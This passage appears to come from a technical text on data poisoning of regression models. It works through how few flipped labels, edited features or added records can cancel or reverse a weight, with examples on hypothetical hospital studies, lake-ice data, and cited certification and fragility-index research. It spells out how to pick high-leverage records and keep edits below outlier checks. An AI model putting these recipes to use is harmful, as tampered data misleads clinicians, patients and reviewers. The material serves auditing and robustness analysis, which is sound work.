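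Reviews sometimes draw general estimates from experiments like this, but those estimates may not apply to regression. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) conclude that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a health-care system whatever the size of its dataset. The experiments they pool involve language models, image networks and systems that learn by trial and error, and none used linear or logistic regression. They attribute the result to the repeated updates these systems make on the same samples. Least squares has a single solution that depends only on the data, and in a study with one yes/no feature, each flipped label moves its group's average by one divided by the size of the group. Since 250 records make up a quarter of Study A, about 6% of Study B and 0.025% of a million-patient dataset,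 there is no reason to expect that altering them would have the same effect on the weights in all three.

Their eight attack scenarios are also projections, "not documented incidents". Their list of insiders is more useful for writing an assumption about who could have altered the data. It includes documentation staff, data analysts and research coordinators, who can alter records as part of their jobs without access to the model's code.

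### A stated assumption for Study A

Suppose that Study A's list of patients comes from the hospital's admissions system and the factor comes from a laboratory system. One outcome coder, who cannot write to either system, entered the deaths. The assumption could then read:

The coder could have changed the recorded outcomes of up to 20 of the 1,000 patients, a poisoning fraction of 2%. The coder saw which patients had the factor, knew that the study would compare death rates, and chose which outcomes to change. Nobody could add or remove patients or change the factor.

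A random audit could justify the limit of 20. Suppose that, after the coder has finished, an auditor checks 150 randomly chosen patients against the national death register and finds no disagreement. If the coder had changed 20 outcomes, the chance that the auditor's sample would miss all of them is just under 4%. Because the sample is random, this figure is the same however the coder chose which records to change. The same check on Study B would only limit the number of changes to about 80, because it limits the share of false outcomes and Study B has four times as many patients.

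A single mismatch with the register would raise the limit. If the coder also decided which patients were eligible for the study, the assumption would have to include removed records. If the assumption stands, the remaining task is to calculate whether 20 well-chosen label changes could cancel a weight of 0.04.

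## How changed labels move a weight

The outcome coder in Study A could have changed up to 20 of the 1,000 recorded outcomes. That is exactly enough to reduce the weight of 0.04 to zero, and one more change would reverse its sign. For least squares, an analyst can calculate how many changes this takes without refitting the model, because each label contributes separately to every weight.

### What each label contributes

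Put the features in a table X, with one row per patient, one column per feature and a column of ones for the intercept. Put the labels in a list y. The least-squares weights are

b = A·y, where A = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

Here Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped, and ⁻¹ stands for the matrix inverse. A has one row per weight and one column per patient, and it depends only on the features. Written out for weight j, the formula is

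bⱼ = Aⱼ₁y₁ + Aⱼ₂y₂ + … + Aⱼₙyₙ

If somebody adds δᵢ to the label of each patient i and leaves the features alone, A stays the same, so

change in bⱼ = Aⱼ₁δ₁ + Aⱼ₂δ₂ + … + Aⱼₙδₙ

Turning a recorded death into a survival makes δᵢ equal to −1, and turning a survival into a death makes it +1. Each flip therefore moves the weight by a fixed amount, regardless of which other labels have changed, and the total change is the sum of these amounts.

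This makes it easy to find the smallest number of flips that turns a positive weight negative. The analyst calculates how much flipping each patient's label would lower the weight, sorts the patients from largest reduction to smallest, and adds up the reductions in that order until the total exceeds the weight. The number of flips is an exact minimum because no other group of the same size could lower the weight further.

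### Counting the flips in the two studies

Each study has one yes/no feature, so a flip moves the weight by one divided by the size of the patient's group.

| | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of one flip, patient with the factor | 0.0020 | 0.0025 |
| Effect of one flip, patient without it | 0.0020 | 0.0003 |
| Flips that cancel the weight | 20 | 16 |
| Flips that reverse its sign | 21 (2.1% of labels) | 17 (0.43%) |
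| The same, with total deaths unchanged | 22 (2.2%) | 30 (0.75%) |
| Flips that remove statistical significance | 2 (0.2%) | 4 (0.1%) |

Study B is four times as large and has the higher z, yet its weight changes sign after fewer flips. Only 400 of its patients have the factor, and this unusual feature value gives each of them more leverage, or pull on the fit. If a coder records 17 of their 48 deaths as survivals, their risk falls from 12% to 7.75%, just below the 8% risk for everyone else.

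A coder who wants to keep the total number of deaths the same must invent a death in one group for each death hidden in the other. In Study A this takes almost no extra flips, because both kinds of flip have the same effect on the weight. In Study B the invented deaths are spread over 3,600 patients and barely move the weight, so the coder needs 30 flips instead of 17. Checking the total against hospital statistics would therefore be more useful in Study B.

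Statistical significance disappears long before the sign changes. Flipping two labels in Study A lowers z from 2.11 to 1.92, using the test that calculates a separate spread for each group. That is below the usual threshold of 1.96. An expert who dismisses any factor with a P above 0.05 would then find no good evidence of a risk, although 998 of the 1,000 labels are correct.

At the same z, a larger sample gives less protection against changed labels. If Study A had four times as many patients and the same z, its standard error would be about half as large, and so would its weight, at about 0.02. Each flip would move the weight by a quarter as much as before, so cancelling it would take about 40 flips instead of 20. But 40 of 4,000 labels is 1%, half the original share, so an attacker who can alter a fixed percentage of records could cancel the larger study's weight more easily.

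Such small numbers of flipped labels are enough only when someone chooses which records to flip. If every label instead has the same chance r of being wrong, the weight shrinks on average to 1 − 2r times its true value. With 2% of labels wrong at random, Study A's weight would fall from 0.04 to about 0.038, give or take roughly 0.009 depending on which labels happened to be wrong. Flipping the same number of deliberately chosen labels would reduce it to zero.

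### From the recorded weight back to the original one

An analyst usually has only the recorded labels and wants to know what weight the original ones would have given. The same calculation works here, because flipping a label back undoes the change. If the coder changed at most 20 labels in Study A, restoring them takes at most 20 flips, so the original weight was between 0 and 0.08. In the original data, then, the factor had either no association with death or a positive one.

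The corresponding range for Study B is much wider. If a check of 150 random patients against the death register found no changed labels, the study's data could still contain up to about 80. With 80 changed labels, the weight could be anywhere between −0.09 and 0.24, so the recorded 0.04 would not establish even its sign.

Knowing what kind of error is possible can narrow the range a great deal. Suppose the hospitals in Study B could have missed deaths but could not have invented them. The true weight could then be negative only if they had missed deaths among patients without the factor, and each of these would move the weight by just 1/3,600. Reversing the sign would take 145 missed deaths, compared with 17 flips if any kind of flip were possible.

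### Unequal effects when there are several features

With more features, the effect of a flip differs from patient to patient. To find Aⱼᵢ, the analyst can predict feature j from all the other features by least squares, subtract the prediction from patient i's actual value, and divide that difference by the sum of the squared differences over all patients. Flipping a label therefore moves the weight most when the patient's value of the feature is far from the value predicted from their other features.

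In the version of Study A that also records whether patients are over 75, the factor made no difference within either age group, and its adjusted weight was 0. Three quarters of the older patients had the factor, compared with one third of the younger ones.

| | Patients | Recorded deaths | Effect of one flip on the factor's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the factor, over 75 | 100 | 16 | 0.0036 |
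| With the factor, 75 or under | 200 | 12 | 0.0032 |
| Without the factor, 75 or under | 400 | 24 | 0.0016 |
| With the factor, over 75 | 300 | 48 | 0.0012 |

An attacker who wants the factor to look dangerous would do best to start with the older patients who do not have it. Recording 12 of their 16 deaths as survivals raises the adjusted weight from 0 to 0.043, slightly above the unadjusted model's 0.04. Moving the unadjusted weight by the same amount would take 22 flips. Adjusting for age removes the confounding but makes the weight easier to move by tampering. The attack would be obvious to anyone who looked at this group separately, because its death rate would fall from 16% to 4%, but a table of weights does not show that rate.

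When two features have a correlation of 0.95, a changed label typically moves either weight about 3.2 times as far as it would if they were uncorrelated. The standard error grows by the same factor, so a large standard error is a sign that the weight is sensitive to tampering as well as to chance.

### The lake that stopped warming

A label that is a quantity, such as a length of stay or a temperature, can change by any amount, so an attacker has to decide how to spread the change over the records. In *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, Mei and Zhu (2015) treated this as an optimisation problem. Their attacker knows the learning method and looks for the smallest change to the data that produces the desired model. They demonstrated attacks that edit features in wine and spam data, and also worked through an example with only one feature.

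The data were the number of days that Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen in each year from 1900 to 2000, 101 records in all. A least-squares line through them has a slope of −0.1, or one frozen day lost per decade. The imaginary attacker wanted to hide this warming trend by changing only the numbers of frozen days.

The best attack depended on how Mei and Zhu measured its cost. When the cost was the sum of the squared changes, large changes were expensive, and the best attack altered nearly every year a little. The formula is

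δᵢ = −bⱼ × Aⱼᵢ / (Aⱼ₁² + Aⱼ₂² + … + Aⱼₙ²)

If the slope is exactly −0.1, this subtracts 5 days from the figure for 1900, adds 5 days to the figure for 2000, and changes the years in between in proportion to their distance from 1950. The attack that minimizes the sum of the absolute changes alters only the year 2000, which has as much leverage as any year in the series. It changes that year's figure by −bⱼ/Aⱼᵢ, or about 172 extra frozen days, and flattens the line just as the first attack does.

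Mei and Zhu suggest that analysts should look for tampering among the most extreme records. That would expose the second attack, because nobody would believe a record that adds almost six months to the time a lake stayed frozen. It would miss the first attack, because those changes lie exactly on a straight line. The new fitted line absorbs them, so each year is as far from the line as before, and a check for outliers or a plot of the errors would look the same as on the honest data. Only another record of the ice, such as a newspaper archive, could reveal the changes.

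A yes/no label can't be changed by such small amounts. Mei and Zhu's method needs labels or features that can vary continuously, and they left label flips in classification to later work.

### Why logistic regression needs an approximation

Logistic regression has no fixed table A. Its weights are those for which, for each feature j, the sum of xᵢⱼ(yᵢ − pᵢ) over all patients is zero. Here xᵢⱼ is patient i's value of feature j, and pᵢ is the patient's predicted probability. Changing one label changes the weights and therefore every pᵢ, which alters the effect of the next change. In Study A, the first death that a coder hides among patients with the factor lowers the logistic weight by 0.019, and the twenty-first lowers it by 0.027.

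With a single yes/no feature this does not matter for the sign, because the odds ratio falls below 1 exactly when the difference in risk falls below 0. The counts of 21 and 17 are therefore correct for the logistic models too. With several features, an analyst can use an approximation in which each patient's effect comes from the table

(XᵀWX)⁻¹Xᵀ

where W contains the values pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) for the original fit. This is accurate for a few flips but gets worse as they accumulate. Applied to Study A, it suggests that 17 flips among patients without the factor would reverse the logistic weight of 0.45. A refit shows that the weight would still be about 0.06, and the true minimum is 21.

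The analyst therefore has to refit the model after choosing the flips. If the refitted weight has the opposite sign, the analyst has proved that this number of flips is enough to reverse the sign. It is harder to determine whether fewer would be enough, since another combination might work better.

Support vector machines can also be linear, but they choose the weights that separate the two classes by as wide a margin as possible and penalise records on the wrong side of it. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) studies an attacker who knows all the training data and may flip a limited number of labels. The same obstacle arises here, because finding the most damaging set of labels to flip is NP-hard, meaning no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time.

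Xiao and colleagues therefore use shortcuts. One looks for flips that the original classifier would get badly wrong but that a new classifier could fit well. It allows fractional flips at first, alternates between fitting the classifier and adjusting the flips, and finally flips the labels with the largest fractions. Another treats the labels as continuous numbers and changes them gradually in the direction that increases the error. A third builds up groups of flips whose effects reinforce each other. All three methods aim to increase classification errors, so the flips they find may not be the ones that most distort a particular weight.

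### Certificates for predictions and for weights

A certificate is a proof that no permitted change to the data could alter a result. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022), in *Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression*, used the sorting argument to certify individual predictions of least-squares models. The prediction for a new patient is a weighted sum of the patient's features, and each model weight is a weighted sum of the training labels, so the prediction is also a weighted sum of the labels. Sorting the labels' effects gives the largest change that k altered labels can cause. The method is exact, and the analyst can restrict which labels may change and by how much.

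Meyer and colleagues tested it on three classification datasets. The table gives the percentage of test cases whose predicted class could not change, whichever labels an attacker picked.

| Share of labels changed | Handwritten digits, 1 or 7 | COMPAS | Income, one US state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 96.3 | 91.8 | 81.4 |
| 1% | 84.4 | 72.8 | 50.7 |
| 2% | 60.8 | 46.6 | 23.3 |

The table shows how many individual predictions depend on a small share of the labels. The attacker may choose a different set of labels for each test case, so one attack on 2% of the labels would not necessarily change 77% of the income predictions.

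Meyer and colleagues also compared Black and White people in the income data for five states. The share of certified predictions was similar for both groups in Georgia, Louisiana and Maryland but differed widely in Wisconsin and Oregon, where Black people make up a very small part of the data. They suggest that better representation makes predictions more robust but leave the proof to later work. The small group with the factor in Study B is a simple version of the same problem.

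A stable prediction does not guarantee a stable weight, but the method is easily adapted to weights. The analyst sorts the labels' effects on the weight, which are the entries in row j of A, instead of their effects on a prediction. Meyer and colleagues calculate the range for each weight as a quick way to bound many predictions at once, but for somebody reading a table of weights, these ranges are the main result. Each range is exact for its own weight, although one set of flips may not be able to push several weights to their limits together. Sorting the labels' effects on the difference between two weights gives the number of flips that would swap their ranks.

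A ridge penalty shows why predictions and weights need separate certificates. Meyer and colleagues could certify more predictions with a stronger penalty, though accuracy fell somewhat. In Study A, however, a ridge penalty on the factor's weight shrinks that weight and the effect of every flip by the same proportion, so the sign still reverses after 21 flips.

Sorting works because the analyst knows that the model is least squares. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who knows only that the victim will train a linear classifier. They studied the smallest number of labels that must change before some linear classifier can fit every label in the altered dataset and give a chosen test case the desired class. They proved that deciding whether this number is below a given limit is NP-complete, so a fast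 general method is unlikely to exist.

Gupta and colleagues instead calculate a lower and an upper limit. For the lower limit, they split the data into small parts, solve each part exactly and add up the results. For the upper limit, they add many copies of the test case with the desired label, train a classifier, and count how many of the original records it misclassifies. Across 15 datasets, the average upper limit ranged from about 1% to 31% of the training records. The two limits can be far apart, averaging 87 and 2,542 for census data with 80,136 records.

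The upper limit does not guarantee a successful attack either, because the victim's software may choose a different classifier from the one Gupta and colleagues found. When they changed the labels and retrained, the test case received the desired class almost every time in some datasets, but only 17% of the time in one set of handwritten digits. Despite their hardness result, sorting gives an exact check of a least-squares weight.

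### Medicine's own count of changed labels

Clinical researchers have a similar measure, the fragility index, for judging how much a trial's result depends on a few patients. It is the smallest number of patients whose outcomes would have to change for a statistically significant result to stop being significant. In *Fragility measures for typical cases*, Alexander, Baer and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to a 1990 proposal by Feinstein, which Walsh and colleagues turned into the count used today in 2014.

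The original procedure starts with the number of patients with and without the event in each of two treatment groups. In the group with fewer events, the researcher changes one patient from no event to an event, recalculates P with Fisher's exact test, a standard test for two-by-two tables, and repeats this until P reaches 0.05. In Study A, this means changing survivors to deaths in the group without the factor. The first change raises P from about 0.045 to about 0.059, so the fragility index is 1. The separate-spread test gave a count of 2 for the same data. Lin and Chu (2022) point out in *Assessing and visualizing fragility of clinical results with binary outcomes in R* that the index depends on the test, the significance level and the groups in which outcomes may change.

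Published values of the fragility index are often very low. Suresh, Go and colleagues (2024), in *The fragility index*, calculated it for 123 randomised trials of head and neck cancer treatments that had reported a significant main result. The trials had a median of 103 patients and a median index of 2. In 42 of them the index was 0 because the published result was not significant under Fisher's test. Suresh, Go and colleagues compare their median index with 8 for the 399 trials from leading general medical journals that Walsh and colleagues examined, and 26 for a set of heart failure trials. In orthopaedics, Abdel Khalik, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Recurring low statistical robustness in orthopaedic surgery*, reviewed 84 earlier studies of the index. Among those that covered a whole subspecialty, the typical median was 3.

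Researchers often compare the index with the number of patients who dropped out before their outcome was known. Suresh and colleagues found that the index was no larger than the number of dropouts in 71 of their 123 trials, and they advise doctors to be wary when dropouts outnumber it. Oeding, Ayeni and colleagues (2024), in *Are orthopaedic randomized controlled trials as statistically fragile as portrayed?*, object that the two numbers are not comparable. They imagine a trial in which 40 of 50 patients recover with one treatment and 26 of 50 with the other, giving a P of 0.006 and an index of 4. If four missing patients came back, two in each group, P could rise to 0.023 at most, and it would take eight returning patients to remove the significance. This is because a flip moves a patient from one outcome to the other, while a returning patient only adds to one. The index is therefore a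 better guide to altered labels than to missing patients.

### Does the index only restate the P value?

A more basic criticism is that the fragility index tells readers little that P has not told them already. *Paediatric surgical trials, their fragility index, and why to avoid using it* repeats the description of it as a "repackaged" P value. Condon, Sexton and colleagues (2020), in *The weakness of fragility index exposed*, studied 43 trials behind the guidelines for severe brain injury. Leaving out two very large ones, they found a correlation of −0.83 between the index and the logarithm of P. (They gave non-significant trials a negative index, which counts the changes needed to reach significance.)

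Condon and colleagues also simulated trials with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a common target in study planning. The median index was 4, compared with 10 for trials with a 90% chance. A low index is therefore expected from an ordinary, well-planned trial and does not suggest that anything went wrong. The index does not correspond exactly to the P value, though, and trials with the same index can have P values that differ by several orders of magnitude.

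The criticism is largely right about significance, because the number of flips needed to remove it depends mainly on how far z is above 1.96, which P also measures. It applies less well to the sign of a weight. Study B has a smaller P than Study A and needs more flips to lose its significance (four compared with two), but it needs fewer to reverse its sign (17 compared with 21). A reader who judged by P would therefore wrongly conclude that Study B's sign was safer from tampering.

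### Repairs to the index

The original procedure sometimes fails to produce a fragility index. *Nonattainability of the Fragility Index* (Heston, 2026) lists every possible table of up to 60 patients. Among the significant tables with exactly 60 patients and unequal numbers of events, 11.5% had no fragility index, as did 2 of 82 published trials with significant results. The procedure always adds events to the group with fewer events. When that group is smaller and already has the higher event rate, adding events widens the difference in rates.

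Study B has this problem. Only 48 patients with the factor died, compared with 288 without it, so the procedure would add deaths to the group with the factor and raise its risk further above 8%. Study B would therefore have no fragility index, even though its sign is easier to reverse, and a review that relied on the index might leave the study out. One solution Heston describes is to allow changes in both groups, as Lin and Chu's software does. Another, Heston's own global fragility index, also lets patients move between the groups, which amounts to editing a feature as well as a label.

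Alexander and colleagues allow changes in either group and in either direction, but they are mainly concerned with which patients the index selects. Their example is a study of 1,629 American smokers, 428 of whom quit. Of those who quit, 102 (24%) died during the study period, compared with 216 (18%) of the 1,201 who continued. The difference is significant, but its fragility index is 6, meaning that changing six patients' outcomes would make it non-significant. All six of these patients quit and then died, as did only 6% of the people in the study. Reversing the sign of the difference would take 26 flips, or 1.6% of the labels.

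Their alternative, first described in the preprint *Fragility Measures For Typical Cases* (2022), is the stochastic fragility index. It is the smallest group size at which, in more than half of all possible groups of patients, changing outcomes within the group could change whether the result is significant. For the smokers, the index is 21. Alexander and colleagues say it better describes how much a result depends on typical patients.

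The ordinary index is the relevant one for a coder who can tamper with every record, because the coder can choose the six most useful patients. The stochastic index is closer to the case of a hospital that receives a roughly random share of all patients and can falsify only their records, though the hospital can still choose which of their outcomes to change.

In the same study, a logistic regression that adjusts for years of smoking lowers the odds ratio for quitting to 1.13 (P = 0.41), so a reader would probably conclude that quitting had no clear association with death. Changing ten labels is enough to make the weight significant, and quitting would then appear harmful. Alexander and colleagues' method picks ten people who quit and survived, and records them as dead. All ten had smoked for only a few years, which gives their labels unusually high leverage on the weight. An attacker limited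 to randomly chosen people would need a group of 209 for a better than even chance of including enough useful labels.

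## How added or edited records change weights and selected features

When only labels change, an analyst can calculate the effect of each change once and add the effects up. Adding a patient or editing a patient's features is harder to analyse because it also changes how much every other record influences the fit. It gives an attacker more power too, because they can choose feature values with high leverage, and a single such record may outweigh hundreds of genuine ones.

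### One added record

Li, Lai and Cui (2020), in *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression*, give the exact effect of adding one record to a least-squares fit:

new weights = old weights + A·x₀(y₀ − x₀ᵀβ₀) / (1 + x₀ᵀA·x₀)

Here x₀ contains the added record's feature values, y₀ is its label, and β₀ contains the old weights. A now stands for (XᵀX)⁻¹, without the Xᵀ that followed it in the formula for label changes. The difference y₀ − x₀ᵀβ₀ is the old model's error on the new record, so a record that the old model predicts perfectly changes no weights, however extreme its values are. The product A·x₀ determines how the change is divided among the weights. The denominator grows with the record's leverage and keeps the change from growing without limit as the features become more extreme.

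Take a model with one feature and no intercept, fitted to 100 records. Both the feature and the label are standardised, so the squares of the feature values add up to 100, and the weight is 0.5. Somebody adds a record with x = 5 and y = −10. The old model predicts 2.5 for it, so the error is −12.5. A is 1/100, and the change in the weight is

(0.01 × 5 × −12.5) / (1 + 0.01 × 25) = −0.5

One record has cancelled the weight. A slightly more extreme one would reverse its sign.

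Li and colleagues measure the size of a record as the square root of the sum of its squared values, including the label. They show how to calculate the most damaging record of a given size without searching for it. In this example, the smallest record that cancels the weight has x = 7.07 and y = −7.07, so its size is 10, compared with 11.2 for the record above.

### Limits on the values

A value five or ten standard deviations from the average is easy to spot. Suppose that the software rejects anything more than two standard deviations out. The attacker can then add records with x = 2 and y = −2. Each one subtracts 4 from the sum of x times y, which was 50, so it takes 13 of them to make the weight negative. (If the model has an intercept, it takes 15, because the intercept absorbs part of the change. The attacker can get back to 13 by putting seven records at x = 2, y = −2 and six at x =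 −2, y = 2.)

More generally, if no standardised value may exceed c, the attacker has to add more than weight/c² times the number of clean records. For a weight of 0.5, this is 12.5% when the limit is two standard deviations and 5.6% when it is three. For a weight of 0.1, it is only 2.5% even when the limit is two. These percentages don't depend on the size of the dataset. Limits force the attacker to add more records, especially against strong associations, but they don't prevent the attack.

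In Studies A and B, the factor and the outcome can only be 0 or 1, which are the tightest possible limits. The table gives the smallest number of alterations needed to reverse the sign of the factor's weight.

| | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| Change outcomes | 21 | 17 |
| Change the recorded factor | 12 | 16 |
| Add patients | 23 | 158 |

Editing the factor requires the fewest changed records in both studies. In Study A, the attacker takes 12 of the 60 patients who had the factor and died, and records them as not having it. This lowers the death rate to 9.8% among patients recorded as having the factor and raises it to 10.2% among the rest. The study still has 1,000 patients and 100 deaths, so the original laboratory results would reveal the edit, but the admissions list and death register would not.

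Adding patients works almost as well as changing outcomes in Study A, where 23 invented deaths without the factor are enough to reverse the sign. It is far less effective in Study B, because it can't remove any of the 48 deaths among the 400 patients with the factor, and each death added to the 3,600 patients without it raises their death rate only slightly. The smallest attack that reverses the sign there adds 47 survivors with the factor and 111 deaths without it, or 4% of the dataset. So a dishonest outcome coder can reverse the sign more easily in Study B, but a hospital that can only invent patients can do so more easily in Study A.

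All of this assumes that the software accepts only 0 and 1. If it doesn't, one invented death with the factor entered as −11 reverses the sign in Study A, and one with −16 does so in Study B. The logistic weights also reverse, because in a model with one feature the weight always has the same sign as the correlation between feature and outcome. The same can happen by accident. Some systems store a missing value as −99, and if nobody removes that code, adding one patient who died and whose factor was recorded as −99 would reverse either study's result.

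### Ordinary values in an unusual combination

When features are correlated, an attacker can badly distort the weights without using any extreme value. In the earlier example of two standardised features with a correlation of 0.95, only the first matters. This time the model is fitted to 1,000 records, which gives weights of 0.5 and 0. An attacker then adds records in which the first feature is 1, the second is −1 and the label is −2. After 17 of these, the weights are about 0 and 0.5, so the irrelevant feature appears to be the one that matters.

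If the features were uncorrelated, the same swap would take 334 such records. It takes fewer when they are correlated because hardly any genuine record has a high value of one feature and a low value of the other. The genuine data therefore barely constrain how the 0.5 is divided between the two features, and a few records with this combination can determine the split.

The 17 records would stand out in a plot of one feature against the other, because the difference between their two values is more than six times its usual standard deviation. Checking each column separately would not reveal them. Testing accuracy would not help much either, because the swapped weights predict almost as well as the correct ones on clean data with the same correlation.

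### Moving one weight and leaving the others alone

An attacker may also want the other weights to look normal, particularly if readers know what they should be. Li and colleagues tested this on 536 days of stock-market returns from June 2009 to February 2011. The model predicts the Istanbul Stock Exchange's return from seven international indexes.

They first tried to change a single weight, ignoring the effect on the others. One added record changed the fourth weight dramatically, and another did the same to the fifth. The most damaging of 10,000 random records of the same size had much less effect. But the calculated records also changed the sixth and seventh weights a good deal, and someone who knew these markets might have wondered why.

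Li and colleagues then looked for a record that would change one weight while keeping the others close to their original values. This is a harder optimisation problem, but their method found the best solution in these tests. One record made the fourth weight much larger and left the others almost unchanged, and another brought the sixth weight to zero without changing the others.

An attacker can change a single weight with one record because, in the one-record formula, the weights change in proportion to A·x₀, where A is the inverse of XᵀX. If x₀ is proportional to one column of XᵀX, then A·x₀ is zero except in the entry for that column's feature, so only that feature's weight changes. With two features correlated at 0.95, a record that changes only the first weight has a second value 0.95 times its first. This matches the usual relationship between the features, so the record's proportions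 would not look odd on a plot of one feature against the other.

A record like this moves the weight much less for a given error, so the attacker has to make it bigger. In the stock-market tests, the records that ignored the side effects had a size of 0.1 or 0.2, and those that avoided them had a size of 1. Returns in this dataset are fractions (0.01 is 1%), so even when spread evenly over the eight values, a size of 1 means a 35% move in every market on the same day. Li and colleagues limited the record's size but did not require it to resemble a real trading day, and an analyst who looked at the data would surely notice this one. Their result is better evidence of what one unchecked record can do than of what an attacker could hide.

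### Editing a column instead of adding records

Someone with access to the whole dataset can avoid conspicuous records by making many smaller edits. Mei and Zhu, whose attack on the lake data changed only labels, also studied an attacker who can change only features. This attacker tries to bring the model's weights close to target values, with a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared edits.

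Their first dataset had 1,600 wines with 11 measured properties, each labeled by whether its quality score passed a threshold. The attacker wanted alcohol to seem like the only property related to quality. To get target weights, Mei and Zhu replaced the quality labels with labels that depended only on whether a wine had more alcohol than average, and trained a model on those. The attack then edited the real dataset until the model trained on it had the same weights. Almost all of the edits were to the alcohol column, and they made alcohol appear strongly related to quality. The attacker's effort, as the paper measures it, was 370, compared with 515 for a simpler method that moved each wine just far enough to fit the target model. The model was a linear support vector machine, whose weights readers interpret in the same way as a regression's.

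The second test used logistic regression on 4,601 emails, with 57 features that give the percentage of each email made up by particular words or characters. The word "credit" was informative about spam, and the attacker wanted the filter to ignore it. The best attack lowered the values for "credit" in spam and raised them in legitimate emails until the weight fell to zero, while the other weights stayed close to their original values. Its effort score was 232, compared with 390 for setting the "credit" column to zero in every email. It was also less obvious, since anyone who opened the file would see a column of zeros.

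After edits like these, the table of weights matches the data, so an analyst who doubted the result and plotted alcohol against quality would see the same false relationship. However, Mei and Zhu's attacks require access to a great many records, which a data vendor or database administrator could realistically have but a single hospital could not.

Correlated features also make this kind of editing more powerful. Li and colleagues considered an attacker who adds one pattern of changes to the entire feature table. They found that the attacker can push a weight as far as they like once the total size of the changes exceeds the table's smallest singular value, which measures how far the table is from having one column that is an exact combination of the others. In the example with 1,000 records and a correlation of 0.95, the attacker could reach this limit by moving each patient's two feature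 values to their average, a typical change of 0.16 standard deviations. The two columns would then be identical, and the data would no longer determine either weight. Just before the columns become identical, small differences between them can produce enormous weights of opposite sign.

### How many records a chosen set of weights requires

Mei and Zhu's attacker starts from target weights. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) shows which targets an attacker can reach by adding records without changing existing ones. The reachable targets differ greatly between linear and logistic regression.

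Fitting minimises the average loss, meaning the squared error in linear regression and the negative log-likelihood in logistic regression. At the minimum, a small change in any weight makes no difference to the loss. If w is the attacker's target, the clean data usually pull away from it. Let g be the gradient of the average loss on the clean data at w, which records how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. The added records have to cancel this gradient exactly. If ε is the poisoning fraction, the condition is

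g + ε × (average gradient of the added records) = 0

In least squares, one record contributes (wᵀx − y)·x to the gradient. An attacker who can choose any values for x and y can give this contribution any size and direction. Lu and colleagues conclude that an attacker can reach any set of weights with any positive poisoning fraction, even with a ridge penalty. In the example with 100 records and a weight of 0.5, adding one record with x = 5 and y = −22.5 changes the weight to exactly −0.5.

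Logistic regression has some protection. Multiply each target weight by the corresponding entry of g and add up the products to get a single number, ⟨w, g⟩. For one added record, the same calculation gives

−t / (1 + exp(t))

where t is positive if the target model would classify the record correctly, and is larger the more confident the model would be. This expression has no upper limit, because a record that the target model gets badly wrong can make it as large as the attacker likes. But it never falls below about −0.278, the value at t = 1.28. If ⟨w, g⟩ is positive, the added records have to supply negative values to cancel it, and each can supply at most 0.278. The poisoning fraction must therefore be at least

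⟨w, g⟩ / 0.278

For example, if ⟨w, g⟩ is 0.05, the attacker has to add at least 18 records for every 100 clean ones, however extreme the added records' values are. If ⟨w, g⟩ is negative, any positive fraction is enough.

⟨w, g⟩ is positive if scaling down all the target weights would improve the fit to the clean data, and negative if scaling them up would. If the attacker wants to halve every honest weight, scaling the target weights up would improve the fit, so ⟨w, g⟩ is negative and the attack needs little poisoned data. If the attacker wants to reverse the sign of every weight, moving the reversed weights closer to zero would improve the fit, so ⟨w, g⟩ is positive and the attack needs at least a minimum amount of poisoned data.

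For example, a logistic model might have no intercept, one feature that is 1 or −1 equally often, and a weight of 0.5 when fitted to unaltered data.

| Target weight | ⟨w, g⟩ | Smallest poisoning fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.015 | Any |
| −0.01 | 0.001 | 0.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.015 | 5.3% |
| −0.5 | 0.122 | 44% |
| 1 | 0.109 | 39% |

Shrinking the weight or pushing it just past zero takes very few added records. Turning it into an equally strong association in the opposite direction takes almost half as many added records as there are genuine ones, and exaggerating it takes only slightly fewer. In a logistic regression table, a large weight is therefore harder to fake by adding records than a small one, so a small weight, or one that seems not to matter, deserves more suspicion.

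This protection applies to the whole set of target weights, including the intercept, so an attacker who cares about only one weight can often get around it. In Study A, a logistic model that swaps the two death rates has an intercept of −1.99 and a weight of −0.45, and producing it requires a poisoning fraction of at least 3.2%. If the attacker keeps the weight at −0.45 but accepts an intercept of −1.90, ⟨w, g⟩ becomes negative and the 3.2% minimum no longer applies. The model then predicts slightly too many deaths in total, which a reader interested in the factor's weight would probably overlook.

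Lu and colleagues tested their threshold with an attack called gradient cancelling, which starts from copies of clean records and adjusts their features until the gradients nearly cancel. On a small artificial dataset that logistic regression could classify perfectly, they chose target weights that misclassified every record. The attack produced those weights when the poisoning fraction was above the threshold, but not when it was below.

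On handwritten digits, an attacker could get close to the target model's accuracy with far fewer poisoned records than the threshold. The honest model's accuracy was 92%, and the target model's was 71 percentage points lower. Reaching the target model exactly would have required poisoned records equal to 115% of the clean ones, but 10% was enough to lower accuracy by 64 points.

In the same experiment, Lu and colleagues also limited the values in the added records to the range of the clean data, which reduced the loss of accuracy at 10% from 64 points to 27.

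### Logistic regression with realistic limits

Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, reported results for an attacker who has to respect such limits from the start. They scaled every feature to lie between 0 and 1 and required the added records to stay within that range. They also fixed the labels of the added records in advance, half positive and half negative, so the attacker could choose only the features. The model had a ridge penalty. The table gives the average fall in test accuracy, in percentage points.

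| Dataset | 5% added | 20% added |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer biopsies | 1.4 | 9.9 |
| Stock-market direction | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Glass from crime scenes | 1.5 | 17.1 |
| US colleges | 14.4 | 18.5 |
| Orange juice brands | 3.5 | 9.3 |
| Banknotes | 13.2 | 28.7 |
| Radar signals | 2.7 | 9.9 |
| Spam | 26.0 | 26.7 |

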